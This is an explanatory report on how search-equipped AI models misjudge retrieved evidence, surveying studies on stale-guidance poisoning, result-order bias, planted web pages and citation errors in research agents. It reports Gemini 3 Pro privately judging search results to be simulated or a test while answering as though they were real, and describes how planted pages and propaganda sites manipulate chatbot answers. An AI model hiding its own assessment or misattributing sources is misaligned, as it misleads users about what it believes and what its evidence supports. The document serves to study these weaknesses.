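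A model with search can still disbelieve what it finds. In February 2026, a user published excerpts from Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning on ordinary questions, with search on. Asked who led the US Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but in its reasoning it had taken the search results, which were dated 2026, as signs of satire or an alternate reality. On a question about the vice president hosting a radio show, it reasoned that the results were almost certainly simulated. It planned to answer as though they were real and add a disclaimer only if necessary. The user said the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer.

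Whether these answers were honest depends on whether the reasoning text records the model's assessment. If it does, the model flatly asserted things it had judged to be fiction, which would be insincere even though the statements were true and the retrieved pages supported them well. This would also resemble the behavior Luo and colleagues found, in which models often note a conflict in their reasoning and leave it out of the reply. But reasoning text is an imperfect record of how a model reaches its answer, and the model may write such doubts without giving them much weight. A reader who sees only the answer loses nothing on a question as simple as who runs a department. The risk is greater when the pages are less clear, because a model that has classed the news as a game has little reason to check it carefully.

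### Why a model might doubt the present

Three explanations are in circulation, and none has been tested on Gemini.

The simplest reason is the training cutoff. A model trained on text that ends in 2024 has often seen that year treated as the present, but has seen later years treated only as the future. The best evidence comes from van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*. They gave models sentence openings such as "In 1960 there" and compared the probabilities of past-tense verbs ("was", "were") with those of present and future ones ("is", "are", "will"). They took the first year for which the past tense was less likely as the model's implied current year. Across 13 open models without chat training, that year was on average within 0.85 years of the training cutoff.

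A system prompt that gave a different year changed the year models stated when asked directly in 94.6% of cases, across 351 target years. It changed the year implied by their verb tenses in only 1.7% of cases. Further training on text with shifted dates made the verb tenses match the target year in just one of eight models.

So a model can report today's date correctly while its language still reflects an earlier one. This fits the published Gemini excerpts, where the model had been given the date but took it for part of a scenario. The link is only suggestive, because van Adrichem and colleagues tested fairly small models, and choosing between "was" and "will" is very different from judging whether a news story is real. Still, their results suggest that telling a model the date may not fully fix the problem. The cutoff also can't explain why some models reject recent news while others with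 similar cutoffs accept it.

Another possible explanation is that developers train and test models on many invented situations, with fictional companies, made-up news and false dates. A model with that history might reasonably guess that a strange headline is part of an exercise. In the February excerpts, the model did consider whether someone was testing it, but a model's comments about its situation are weak evidence of what caused them.

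The last conjecture concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a page to take control of the model that reads it. Developers train models to resist this, and a model trained to distrust instructions in pages might also distrust the information in them. This is plausible, and it would be awkward for developers because a safety measure would be causing factual errors, but none of the experiments described here supports it. A developer could test both of these conjectures by comparing versions of a model from before and after the relevant training on the same set of surprising but true news stories.

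### Replaying a model's own mistake

In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) measured how often models reject evidence, which anecdotes about Gemini can't show. They asked four open models the 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions closed-book and kept the wrong answers. Then they asked those questions again, without a search tool but with up to 3,000 words of passages that contained the right answer. In some runs the conversation already included the model's wrong answer, stated as "The answer is" followed by the name. In others the user claimed to be certain of that name and asked the model to confirm it.

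The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same passages and no earlier answer.

| Model | Model's own confident answer | User insists on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.0 | −3.5 |
| Gemma 4 | −1.1 | −2.4 |
| gpt-oss | −2.0 | −12.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | −16.1 | −32.9 |

Three of the four models corrected themselves almost as well as if they had never made the mistake. But Nemotron's accuracy fell from 73% to 57% after its own confident answer, and to 40% when the user insisted, even though the right answer was in the context each time. Size doesn't explain the difference, because the Qwen model is about as large. Training is the more likely cause, although the experiment can't show which part of it.

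gpt-oss mostly failed in another way. Out of 468 questions that it had answered correctly from the passages alone, the insistent user led it to abstain on 34 and to adopt the wrong answer on 19. The user had asked for confirmation, so some of these abstentions may just be refusals to confirm something false. Such a refusal is honest, if unhelpful when the right answer is in the passages. The insistent version also changed the speaker and the request together, so it doesn't isolate attachment to memory, and the same goes for wrong hypotheses supplied by users in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), where trust in the user or a wish to please could have the same effect.

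The earlier answer did more harm when the passages were on the right topic but did not contain the solution. Gemma had abstained on 383 of these questions. When its own confident answer was already in the conversation, it repeated that wrong answer on 160 of them and gave a different wrong answer on 31. The passages had not changed, so the appearance of having already committed to an answer was enough to turn an honest abstention into a false claim on about half of the questions.

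Jeripity Venkata's results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 point to a similar tendency, but the documents in that test were false, so keeping the earlier answer was usually right. A model that keeps to its earlier answers is harder to mislead but also harder to correct, and in a long conversation it has many earlier answers to keep to.

### The page that nobody opened

Pagadala and colleagues gave two of the models a search tool to test whether these errors persist when the agent has to find the evidence itself. On 100 questions, they compared runs that began with a tentative wrong guess to runs that began with no guess. Starting with the guess raised the share of final answers that matched it from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron.

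Very few of these agents had rejected the right page. Nemotron repeated its error 21 times, and its search never returned the right page in those runs. Qwen3.5 repeated its error ten times. The right page was among its search results in eight of those runs, and it opened the page in three. Nemotron's accuracy was no lower with the wrong guess than without it (19% compared with 13%), so the guess seems mainly to have affected which wrong answer the model gave.

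In a smaller test, with 25 questions for Qwen3.5 and 26 for Nemotron, Pagadala and colleagues put the right page at the top of the first list of results, with its usual title and a 500-character preview. The agents still opened a page with the decisive passage in only 36–46% of runs. Some previews may have contained enough to answer the question, but the agents' accuracy suggests that most did not. When the researchers instead put the decisive passage in the model's context at the start, accuracy was 51.0 points higher for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points higher for Nemotron than with a neutral passage, and 57.1 and 26.0 points higher than with ordinary search.

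Nemotron gained less partly because it often kept searching until it ran out of rounds. In 19 of its 51 completed runs with the decisive passage, it reached the 20-round limit and returned no answer. When it gave a readable answer, it was right 21 times out of 26. For Qwen3.5, the difference between listing a page and supplying its text is too large to put down to chance, though the samples are small and the margins of error wide, particularly for Nemotron.

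These results give reason to doubt that better search engines will remove most of the remaining errors. Pagadala and colleagues tested one improvement, increasing the number of results per search from five to 20. The agents' searches then returned 8.6 percentage points more of the documents that contained the answer, but accuracy rose by only half a point, with a margin of error of more than five points either way. Better results do little for an agent that doesn't open them. Developers might gain more by having the software fetch the text of the top results automatically, though this would also fill the context with pages that turn out to be useless or wrong.

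### After a correction appears

These experiments used open models and fixed libraries. Full Fact's trial, which began in February 2026, is closer to what the public uses because it covered ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models. Its staff recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. Many of the models corrected themselves after Full Fact published its article, often citing it. Every model that had accepted a fake photograph of a damaged Ryanair window as genuine later rejected it.

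Other errors persisted even when a fact check was available. Grok and one Gemini model used Full Fact's article to identify a picture of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II Moon mission, as AI-generated, but two other Gemini models still called it real. Grok had also attributed an invented quotation to Zohran Mamdani. After the fact check appeared, it dropped the quotation but denied that Mamdani was mayor of New York. The denial looks like outdated memory, since he took office only in January 2026, so an answer can draw on a fresh page for one detail and on old memory for another.

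Google objected that the trial used out-of-date models through a developer channel, and said that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when it retested them. OpenAI made a similar point about the channel. The objection is fair about how often the errors occur, because a product's own software may search more readily than the bare model. But it doesn't explain every case, since Gemini 3.1 Pro, from Google's latest generation at the time, was one of the models that repeated an error after the correction was public. Without logs, nobody outside the companies can tell whether it failed to search, missed the article, or read it and rejected it.

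The evidence so far suggests that models seldom reject a clear page they have read. Gemini 3 and Nemotron have done so, and an earlier answer in the conversation makes it more likely, but models more often keep an old belief because they didn't search or didn't open the pages they found. This supports the defenders of search on how models treat a good page once they have it, but counts against their assumption that a model with access to search will use it when it matters. The critics are right that a user can't see when a model hasn't searched.

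Researchers need logs of current assistants answering questions about recently changed facts to settle which failure matters most. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) already does much of what such a study needs. It collected 225 facts in areas such as drug regulation, finance and sport that changed after 16 February 2026. It tested GPT-5.6 Luna on them with the model's own web search and, for nearly every fact, gave several models the same list of ten results. A larger version, with questions that don't hint at any change, could count how many wrong answers came from a model that never searched, never opened the page, or opened it but still answered from memory. If the last group were the largest, better search habits would not be enough, and developers would have to change how models revise their beliefs.

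## When models believe pages they should doubt

In 2024, a search engine recommended putting glue in pizza sauce, accurately repeating a joke from a forum. The text of such a joke may give little sign that it is one, but readers recognise it because they already know that glue isn't food and that people on forums make jokes. The model had very probably learned both facts in training but still repeated the advice. Doubting every page wouldn't have solved the problem, since Gemini 3 later made the opposite mistake and took real news for satire.

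A chatbot can do more harm by repeating false information from a serious, authoritative page than by suggesting that people eat glue, which few will do. This is especially true if the page was correct when published but is now out of date.

### Guidance that has lapsed

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 cases in which official advice or rules were reversed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. For example, guidelines used to recommend beta-blockers routinely for heart attack patients whose hearts still pumped normally, but have since withdrawn or narrowed that advice. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ended a forty-year-old doctrine under which judges deferred to federal agencies.

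Twelve models correctly answered 88–100% of questions about medical reversals that were settled years before their training, but only 61–90% of questions about recent ones (which may also have been harder). This gap is a good reason to give a model documents, provided they are current.

Ahmed and colleagues first asked each question without documents and kept the ones the model answered correctly. They then added one line of outdated official advice, labelled with its year, to the context and asked again. If the model no longer gave the current answer, they counted the answer as poisoned.

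On medical questions, Llama 3.1 8B lost 30% of its correct answers and Qwen2.5 7B lost 37%, even though the prompt did not include an instruction to trust the document. Outside medicine, Llama lost 15–17% and Qwen lost 29–44%. When the prompt instructed the models to follow the document wherever it conflicted with their prior knowledge, the losses on medical questions rose to 66% for Llama and 75% for Qwen.

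The higher pair of figures partly measures obedience, because a model that gives the old advice after receiving this instruction is doing what it was told. Much of the blame belongs to whoever wrote the prompt, but the model shares some of it, since the two or three sentences requested left room to mention that the advice may have changed. The lower pair is better evidence of misplaced trust. Both pairs come from small models, each tested on about 50 questions.

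Larger models did no better. Ahmed and colleagues tested four Llama and Qwen models in all four fields, telling them to follow the document and adding a heading that falsely called it the "most current" one. Poisoning rates ranged from 17% to 91%. They were lowest in software and highest in medicine, where Llama 3.1 70B lost 58 of 64 correct answers, a larger share than the 8B version lost. The heading made no detectable difference when the instruction was present, but without the instruction it raised Qwen 7B's poisoning rate in medicine from 37% to 61%.

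GPT-5.5 answered 92–100% of the questions correctly without documents. Given an outdated document, it failed 74 of the 83 medical questions it had answered correctly without one, 12 of 46 in law, and 4 of 33 in software and platform policy. Ahmed and colleagues don't state whether its prompt included the instruction to follow the document. If it did, the 89% failure rate in medicine is weak evidence about the model's own judgement, because the model was doing what it was told.

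When the researchers supplied the current advice under the same instruction, none of six open models changed a correct medical answer to a wrong one, and the models corrected 97–100% of their wrong answers. The models could use a document, but they followed outdated documents as well as good ones, as one would expect of models trained to answer from the text they are given.

Some models could express doubt when asked directly. In a separate test, Qwen 7B had to label each piece of medical advice as current, superseded or uncertain, given its date and the date of the question. It labeled 86 of the 87 current items current and 76 of the 87 outdated ones uncertain. Yet on 49 questions where it had expressed doubt about the outdated advice and was otherwise able to give the right answer, it answered wrongly 36 times when told to follow the document. Llama 8B's labels were less useful because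 it called every outdated item superseded, but also 39 of the current ones. A model that expresses doubt about a source in response to one prompt and states its content as fact in response to another is failing in honesty as well as accuracy, although here the instruction to follow the document was again partly responsible.

### Changing only the date

An outdated document and a current one recommend different things, so comparing a model's answers with each can't show whether it pays attention to time. Ahmed and colleagues therefore chose 50 reversals for which an official source showed when the old advice stopped applying. They gave the model the same old document twice and had it pick one of two answers each time. Only the question's date changed, from one when the advice was still valid to a later one.

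The score is the share of old answers at the earlier date minus the share at the later date. A model that always switches at the right time scores 1, and a model that ignores the date scores 0. In two other versions, the prompt stated when the advice had lapsed, either in a sentence or in a small table.

| Model | Dates only | Lapse stated in a sentence | Lapse stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
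| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The two large models switched correctly on only 6 and 7 of the 50 items with dates alone, but on 47 to 50 once the prompt stated the lapse.

This is probably because the two versions test different abilities. A guideline from 2015 may still hold in 2025, since age alone doesn't make most documents wrong. When given only the dates, the model must have learned in training that the advice changed and roughly when, which is impossible for changes after its training cutoff. When the prompt states the lapse, the model only has to check whether one date falls after another. Large models do this almost perfectly, but small ones still struggle.

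Experiments on the two large models' internal activations fit this explanation. Ahmed and colleagues found components that helped the models use the lapse date and were also active when the models compared ordinary dates or checked a number against a threshold. The models seem to use a general ability to compare.

A model can score low in the first column without being gullible, because one that ignores the document and gives today's answer at both dates also scores 0. The test shows that models don't adjust to the date, but not whether they believe the document too readily or ignore it.

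Few web pages are marked as out of date, so a search system has to infer it. Ahmed and colleagues re-ranked search results by relevance and recency, with a small bonus for text that mentions replacing earlier advice. For Qwen 7B and GPT-4o in law and medicine, poisoning fell by 4.6 to 10 points when the documents had correct dates, but remained at 53–61%. The benefit nearly disappeared when dates were missing, and when dates were wrong the system never selected the current document. Dates on real pages are often missing or refer to the last redesign of the site, so recency looks like a weak defence by itself. Publishers may help more by labelling old pages, for example by writing "replaced in March 2026" at the top.

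### The order of the results

The study *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* measured what happens when the first search result gives the wrong answer. Xiao and Yu of Amazon Web Services built small fictional worlds of about 20 very short documents, so that no model could already know the answers. One question asks who directed an invented symposium in 2003. Three documents name Ines Ashdown, the correct answer, and two name Maren Morrow. The first list of results always contained one document for each name and one irrelevant document. The two versions of the test differed only in which name came first.

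In a comparison version, the models had no search tool and received the full text of all five relevant documents, with either a right or a wrong one first. In separate worlds, the user suggested a wrong answer. The first two columns of the table show the increase in wrong answers when the wrong document came first, and the last column shows the drop in accuracy after a wrong suggestion, all in percentage points.

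| Model | Wrong page first, with search | Wrong page first, all text supplied | Wrong suggestion from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 0.5 | 15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | −1.0 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 0.0 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 7.5 | 34.0 |
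| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 21.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.5 | 21.5 |

Putting the wrong page first raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 to 66 points in nine of the ten models. The tenth, Claude Fable 5, returned too many empty responses for a reliable estimate. When the models were given all the text, page order affected only Qwen3-Next.

The two versions also differ in how much evidence the model sees, so the comparison doesn't show that searching itself makes models careless. The agents had only three tool calls. After one search, an agent could open the two competing documents and find that each made its claim in a single unsupported sentence, which gave it little reason to prefer either. A model given all five documents could see that three disagreed with the other two. Part of the improvement may therefore come from seeing the majority, and the researchers warn that the comparison doesn't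 test order alone.

When one sentence contradicts another, the sensible response is to report the disagreement. Some agents did this, with GLM-5 declining to choose in 89% of its runs and Sonnet 4.6 in 67%, but Opus 5 declined in only 3%. GLM-5's high rate also helps explain why its order effect was so small. The agents that did choose let a page's position in the list determine which claim they accepted.

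Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol made this mistake in different ways. When the wrong page came first, Opus 5 didn't open the correct page in 142 of 200 runs, and it named the wrong person in 43% of those 142. It never named the wrong person in the 58 runs where it opened the correct page. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the correct page in 193 runs and still named the wrong person in 69% of them. Reading more might help Opus 5, but it would do little for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had already read both pages.

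### When the user suggests the answer

For the last column of the table, the user named a wrong candidate, admitted to being unsure and asked the agent to check, as a careful person might. These worlds had three documents on each side, but here the agent had a good reason to prefer one side, because first-hand records from the time supported the correct answer and later records supported the wrong one.

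GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol lost more than 40 points. In the logs, the problem began with their queries. After a wrong suggestion, 79% of Luna's queries contained the suggested name, compared with 14% when the user suggested nothing. The search tool matched keywords, so it returned pages mentioning that name. Documents with the correct answer appeared in only about 21% of Luna's runs, down from 76%. When the agent opened such a document, Luna gave the wrong name 12% of the time and Sol never did. Both models had more trouble searching for contrary evidence than weighing it. A modern search engine that matches by meaning might have returned more of that evidence, so the size of the loss may be different in real products.

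MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and Haiku 4.5 found the contrary documents about as often as before and usually opened them, but their accuracy still fell. MiniMax gave the wrong name in 45% of the runs in which it had opened a document with the right one.

Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss. Even Opus 5, which put the suggested name in 29% of its queries, found and opened the contrary documents as often as it did without a suggestion. This is encouraging because it shows that an agent can check a user's guess without adopting it. But result order still affected all three models, so resistance to one kind of misleading start doesn't guarantee resistance to another.

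Xiao and Yu also tried adding a line to the prompt that told agents to search for evidence against their leading answer. Accuracy after a wrong suggestion rose by 40 points for Sol, 30 for Luna and GLM-5, and 23 for Qwen3-Next. MiniMax opened more of the contrary documents but became 10.5 points less accurate. The researchers call these trials exploratory, but the results suggest that a one-line instruction can correct a bad search habit, and that it may reduce accuracy in a model that handles conflicting evidence badly.

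### One false page among thousands

The worlds in that study were tiny, and the agents had few tool calls. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) used four much larger fictional worlds, with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, some reliable and some not. Agents could search and read for up to 100 rounds, and the prompt told them to be sceptical and to compare sources. In half of the runs, the researchers added a single false article at the top of the first list of results and left all the true articles available.

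| Model | Accuracy without the false article | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

The agents barely searched more when the false article was present. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 tool calls without it and 6.61 with it. Stated confidence also stayed high while accuracy fell sharply, so a user would have had no warning.

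One question asks for the maximum fine under an invented law. At least four articles give $2.5 million. The false article gives $8.7 million, cites a study that doesn't exist, and claims that the "much-cited" lower figure comes from an abandoned draft. In one run, GPT-4o searched once, read only this article, and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles, including true ones, and still chose the false figure. The false article may have worked partly because it gave the reader a reason to dismiss the true articles in advance.

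People did far better under the same conditions, scoring 98% without the false article and 93% with it. These scores show that the questions were answerable, which is all Shah and Ozgur use them to show. The comparison somewhat overstates people's advantage because participants answered each question in both conditions, so some had already found the correct answer before they saw the false article. The sample was also limited to 50 questions from one world.

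The test has other limitations. Two smaller models, o4-mini and o1-mini, scored almost zero even without the false article, so the task was hard for reasons unrelated to deception. All six models are now old. The researchers also never placed the false article lower in the list, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from its position and how much from its presence. Xiao and Yu's experiment is better evidence about position because it changed only the order of the documents, and it found the same weakness in models from 2026.

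The worlds were invented, and the researchers removed questions that GPT-5 could answer without searching. The decision model for conflicts requires an agent to weigh its memory against what it reads, but these agents had no useful memory to weigh against the false article. They could still have caught the error by comparing sites, since the true figure appeared on several independent sites and the false one on only one.

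### Partisan sites that look like local news

Searches about American politics can return weak sources even when no researcher has planted them. In September 2026, NewsGuard published an audit of how chatbots handle sites that look like local newspapers but belong to political networks. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), NewsGuard collected 168 answers from seven chatbots, using election prompts that involved six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites. The chatbots cited at least one such site in 48.2% of the answers, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan.

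ChatGPT cited these sites most often, in 70.8% of its answers, and Grok least often, in 29.2%. The others ranged from 37.5% for Meta AI to 54.2% for Copilot and Perplexity. Each chatbot gave only 24 answers, so only the largest differences are meaningful. Left-leaning sites appeared about three times as often as right-leaning ones, perhaps only because the left-leaning networks published much more at the time.

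NewsGuard, which has a commercial interest in such findings, built its prompts around these sites, so the 48.2% doesn't measure how often election answers in general rely on them. The audit also didn't test whether the answers were true, and a partisan article can be accurate. The missing disclosure is the more serious finding, and the choice of prompts does little to explain it. If an answer correctly cites "The Alaska Independent" but doesn't say who owns it, a voter will probably mistake it for a newspaper. The Juneau Independent, an unrelated local outlet, had identified the organisation behind the site on 7 August, weeks before the audit appeared, so a search could have found that information.

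NPR found a similar pattern when it asked ChatGPT about close races for the House of Representatives before the midterm elections. About half of the responses cited a network of supposed local news sites that promote Democrats. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) describes one answer about which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, a site whose 16 stories are all about McCann. NPR couldn't find out who runs the network. Huo's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) reports that Google's products avoided promoting the sites, so search companies can evidently filter out at least some of this material.

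The Washington Post tested chatbots on election questions in October and found that they often cited the Ballot Brief, an obscure voter guide that one man controls and built with AI. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes the Post's finding that ChatGPT cited the guide in 22% of its answers and Copilot in 75%. A chatbot's choice of sources can apparently get worse within a short time, since Claude at first relied on established guides from nonprofit groups but frequently linked to the Ballot Brief in the second round of tests.

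Influence of this kind needn't involve deception. The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) describes Dustin Lloyd, a candidate for Missouri's state legislature, who found that chatbots had little information about his focus on small businesses. He published questions and answers about himself on his campaign site, and the chatbots began to use them. A candidate's site is a good source for his stated positions but a poor one for whether he would do a good job, and a chatbot has to keep the two separate in its answer.

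### Planted pages

In February 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain tested how easily he could get chatbots to repeat a false claim. He published a page on his personal website with an invented ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, and put himself first. His article *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* recounts that ChatGPT and Google's AI were soon repeating the claim to anyone who asked. The Donut's *It's surprisingly easy to 'hack' the leading AI chatbots* (2026) reports that this took less than 24 hours and that Claude reportedly wasn't fooled.

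The topic made the trick easy. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that almost nobody searches for this topic, so one page could dominate the results. No other page contradicted Germain's, and no model had learned the true ranking, because none exists. An honest answer would have said that the only source for the claim was the journalist's own website, and a model only had to check who published the page to know this.

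Political operators exploit the same weakness on more serious subjects. Lawfare describes state-backed propaganda outlets that imitate legitimate media and write to rank well in search results, often mainly to get false claims into AI models. On 20 October 2026, a day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video linked to Russia accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its false claims. In NPR and NewsGuard's test, chatbots had debunked most of the older propaganda, but this story was new.

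These cases show that one page can be enough to plant an answer when nothing else covers the subject. But they are single cases, and journalists write about the tests that work, so we can't tell from them how often ordinary users get a planted answer.

*Look It Up* gives a rough idea of the ordinary risk. When GPT-5 mini searched the real web, it lost only about 8% of the answers it had got right from memory. This is much less than the 30–37% that Ahmed and colleagues measured, because most pages a search returns on a settled fact are right. The risk is concentrated where guidance has changed, few pages exist, or someone wants a particular answer to appear.

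In those areas, the evidence strongly favours weighing sources over simply following the text on the page. A model that knows nothing about the subject has to compare pages with each other and check who published them. The experiments don't show how much trusting bad pages harms current assistants' answers in daily use. To find out, researchers could sample real questions about recently changed guidance and obscure subjects, run them with search on and off, and keep the logs. They would count the correct answers that a bad page overturned, the wrong answers that a good page corrected, and how often the assistant warned the user about a doubtful source. If bad pages rarely overturned correct answers even on these questions, or the assistant nearly always gave a warning when they did, following the page would be a reasonable default.

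## When models misread or go beyond the pages they found

A model can find an accurate page, rely on it, and still give an answer the page doesn't support. This was rare in the tests by Liu and colleagues and by Suzgun and colleagues, but those used short multiple-choice questions that a single page could usually answer. Models have much more trouble when the pages answer a slightly different question, or when they have to combine many pages into a report.

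### Four kinds of misreading

A model may answer a question similar to the one it was asked. *Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that must name the official winner of the Best Picture award. The agent finds an accurate page about the film that the presenters first announced by mistake, and names that film.

A model may also leave out a qualification. According to its website, Heathrow allows 2-litre containers except on flights to Australia. If an answer omits that exception, a traveller to Sydney who relies on it could lose a bottle of sun cream, even though the cited page is correct.

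When a model merges several sources, it can cite one for a claim that came from another. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, describe an agent that wrote about the accounting firm PwC's $1 billion investment in AI. The agent added that this was roughly 0.5% of annual fee income, and cited a PwC press release for the whole sentence. The release gives the $1 billion but not the percentage, which came from a LinkedIn post and another PwC article.

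Finally, a model may add detail from memory. Another agent in the same study summarised Japanese research on what consumers would pay for safer food, and two parts of its sentence were not in the material it had received. Some of these details are on the cited web page, so the model had probably learned about the subject in training. Such additions can be true, as can merged sentences, so a test of accuracy alone may miss both.

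### True pages about the wrong question

Zhang and colleagues measured how often agents answer a question similar to the one they were asked. They took 100 questions from each of four existing benchmarks and had GPT-5.4 change one condition in each, changing the answer but keeping the wording similar. For example, a question about how many studio albums the singer Mercedes Sosa released between 2000 and 2009 became one about 2001 to 2009, whose answer is two. They kept a rewrite only if a separate check found that it was unambiguous, that evidence supported the new answer, and that the original answer no longer fitted.

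The researchers then wrote ten short web pages for each question. Each page stated or paraphrased the rewritten question and gave its answer. For three of the benchmarks, they mixed these pages with real Google results, ranked everything by similarity to the agent's query and returned the top ten. For BrowseComp-Plus, they added the pages to that benchmark's fixed library. The agents still had to answer the original questions.

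The table averages the results over the four benchmarks, in percent.

| Model | Accuracy without the added pages | Accuracy with them | Gave the neighbouring answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 47.8 | 38.8 | 24.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.6 | 38.1 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.6 | 56.3 | 9.3 |

Accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 points across the twelve combinations of model and benchmark. Tongyi's accuracy on XBench, a set of search questions, fell the most, from 69.3% to 52.0%.

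The agents' accuracy fell by less than the share of questions on which they gave the neighbouring answer, largely because they often gave it on questions they would have got wrong anyway. On XBench, Tongyi gave it on 20.7% of the questions it had answered correctly without the added pages and on 41.3% of the others. Replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't lower accuracy, but it can make the error harder to catch, because the agent can now cite a clear and truthful page for its answer.

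Gemini's resistance may come more from which pages it opens than from how it reads them. In the logs for 100 XBench questions, the added pages appeared in the search results every time for both Gemini and Tongyi, but Tongyi opened at least one of them in 74 runs and Gemini in two. On BrowseComp-Plus, Gemini's accuracy rose from 43.0% to 52.3% with the added pages, and in at least one case the model used the neighbouring answer as a clue to the right one.

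The test is harsher than ordinary search in one respect, because all ten pages repeated the same answer. In a separate trial with Tongyi, accuracy was 49.5% with ten such pages and 73.0% when the pages covered several different neighbouring questions. Some of the pages were probably false, since human checkers who audited 40 rewrites confirmed the new answer as correct in 34. The rates in the last column also include any runs in which the agent would have made the same mistake without these pages, such as miscounting a singer's albums.

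Zhang and colleagues also tried a simple remedy with GPT-5 mini on XBench. They told the model to keep the original question and its conditions fixed, and to state exactly what each piece of evidence supported before using it. The share of neighbouring answers fell from 20.7% to 14.3% (95% interval for the reduction: 0.7 to 12 points). Accuracy with the added pages rose only from 52.0% to 53.7%, so the instruction seems mostly to have replaced neighbouring answers with other wrong answers or with no answer.

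This matters even when nobody plants such pages, because the web is full of accurate pages about last year's rules, another country's law or a different airport. Checking these pages for false statements wouldn't reveal the problem. Zhang and colleagues also worry that sellers could exploit the weakness by publishing truthful product pages that closely match a request for recommendations but fail one of its conditions.

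### Where a report goes wrong

Deep research systems have many more chances to distort a source. Hirsch and colleagues studied three open-source systems, Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, which held the top three places among open systems on a well-known benchmark. In all three, a searcher condenses web pages, a researcher turns the condensed text into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. Hirsch and colleagues compare this to a game of telephone because each agent rewords the previous agent's text and can lose both the content and the citation.

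To find out where an error began, they start with a sentence in the final report that needs a source and whose citations don't support it. They then use a judge model, GPT-5 mini, to examine the agent that wrote the sentence:

1. The judge collects every passage in the agent's input that supports the sentence. If the passages together don't fully support it, the error is a hallucination.
2. It sets aside passages that came without a citation. If the remaining ones are no longer enough, the agent relied on uncited input.
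3. It looks for citations on the sentence itself. If there are none, the error is an uncited output.
4. It keeps only the passages whose citations all appear on the sentence. If these don't support the whole sentence, the citations are insufficient.
5. If the sentence passes every check, the judge moves back to the agents that wrote the supporting passages and repeats the process, until it finds an error or reaches an original page.

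The PwC sentence failed at step 4. A sentence about Warren Buffett's plans for his company's shareholdings failed at step 3 because the orchestrator reworded a researcher's note and dropped the link to Buffett's 1992 letter to shareholders. Human annotators checked 50 sentences and agreed with the judge on 76% of them.

Hirsch and colleagues also ran steps 1 to 4 on random samples of each agent's output from 20 research tasks. The table gives the percentage of sampled sentences with a mistake, except in the first row, which gives the percentage of sampled excerpts with one.

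| Output | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excerpts from one page | 3.8 | 6.4 | – |
| Summary of one page | – | 0.9 | 14.9 |
| Summary of several pages | 62.0 | – | – |
| Researcher's notes | 70.8 | 46.6 | 50.0 |
| Draft chapters | – | 61.6 | – |
| Orchestrator's text | 30.9 | 16.8 | 92.5 |

Agents that worked on a single page made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of cases, compared with 62.0% for AI-Q's summaries across several pages. A true sentence with a missing citation also counts as a mistake, so the share of false sentences in AI-Q's summaries could be lower than 62.0%. The comparison also isn't controlled, because an outside search service wrote AI-Q's summaries, while MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit used two other models for theirs.

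The researchers' notes are better evidence that models struggle to combine sources. In AI-Q, 79% of the mistakes in these notes were hallucinations, or about 56% of all the sentences sampled. In MS-Agent, hallucinations made up about 43% of the sentences. Around half of the sentences therefore contained something the agent hadn't read, though this count treats a sentence with one small unsupported addition the same as one that is entirely invented.

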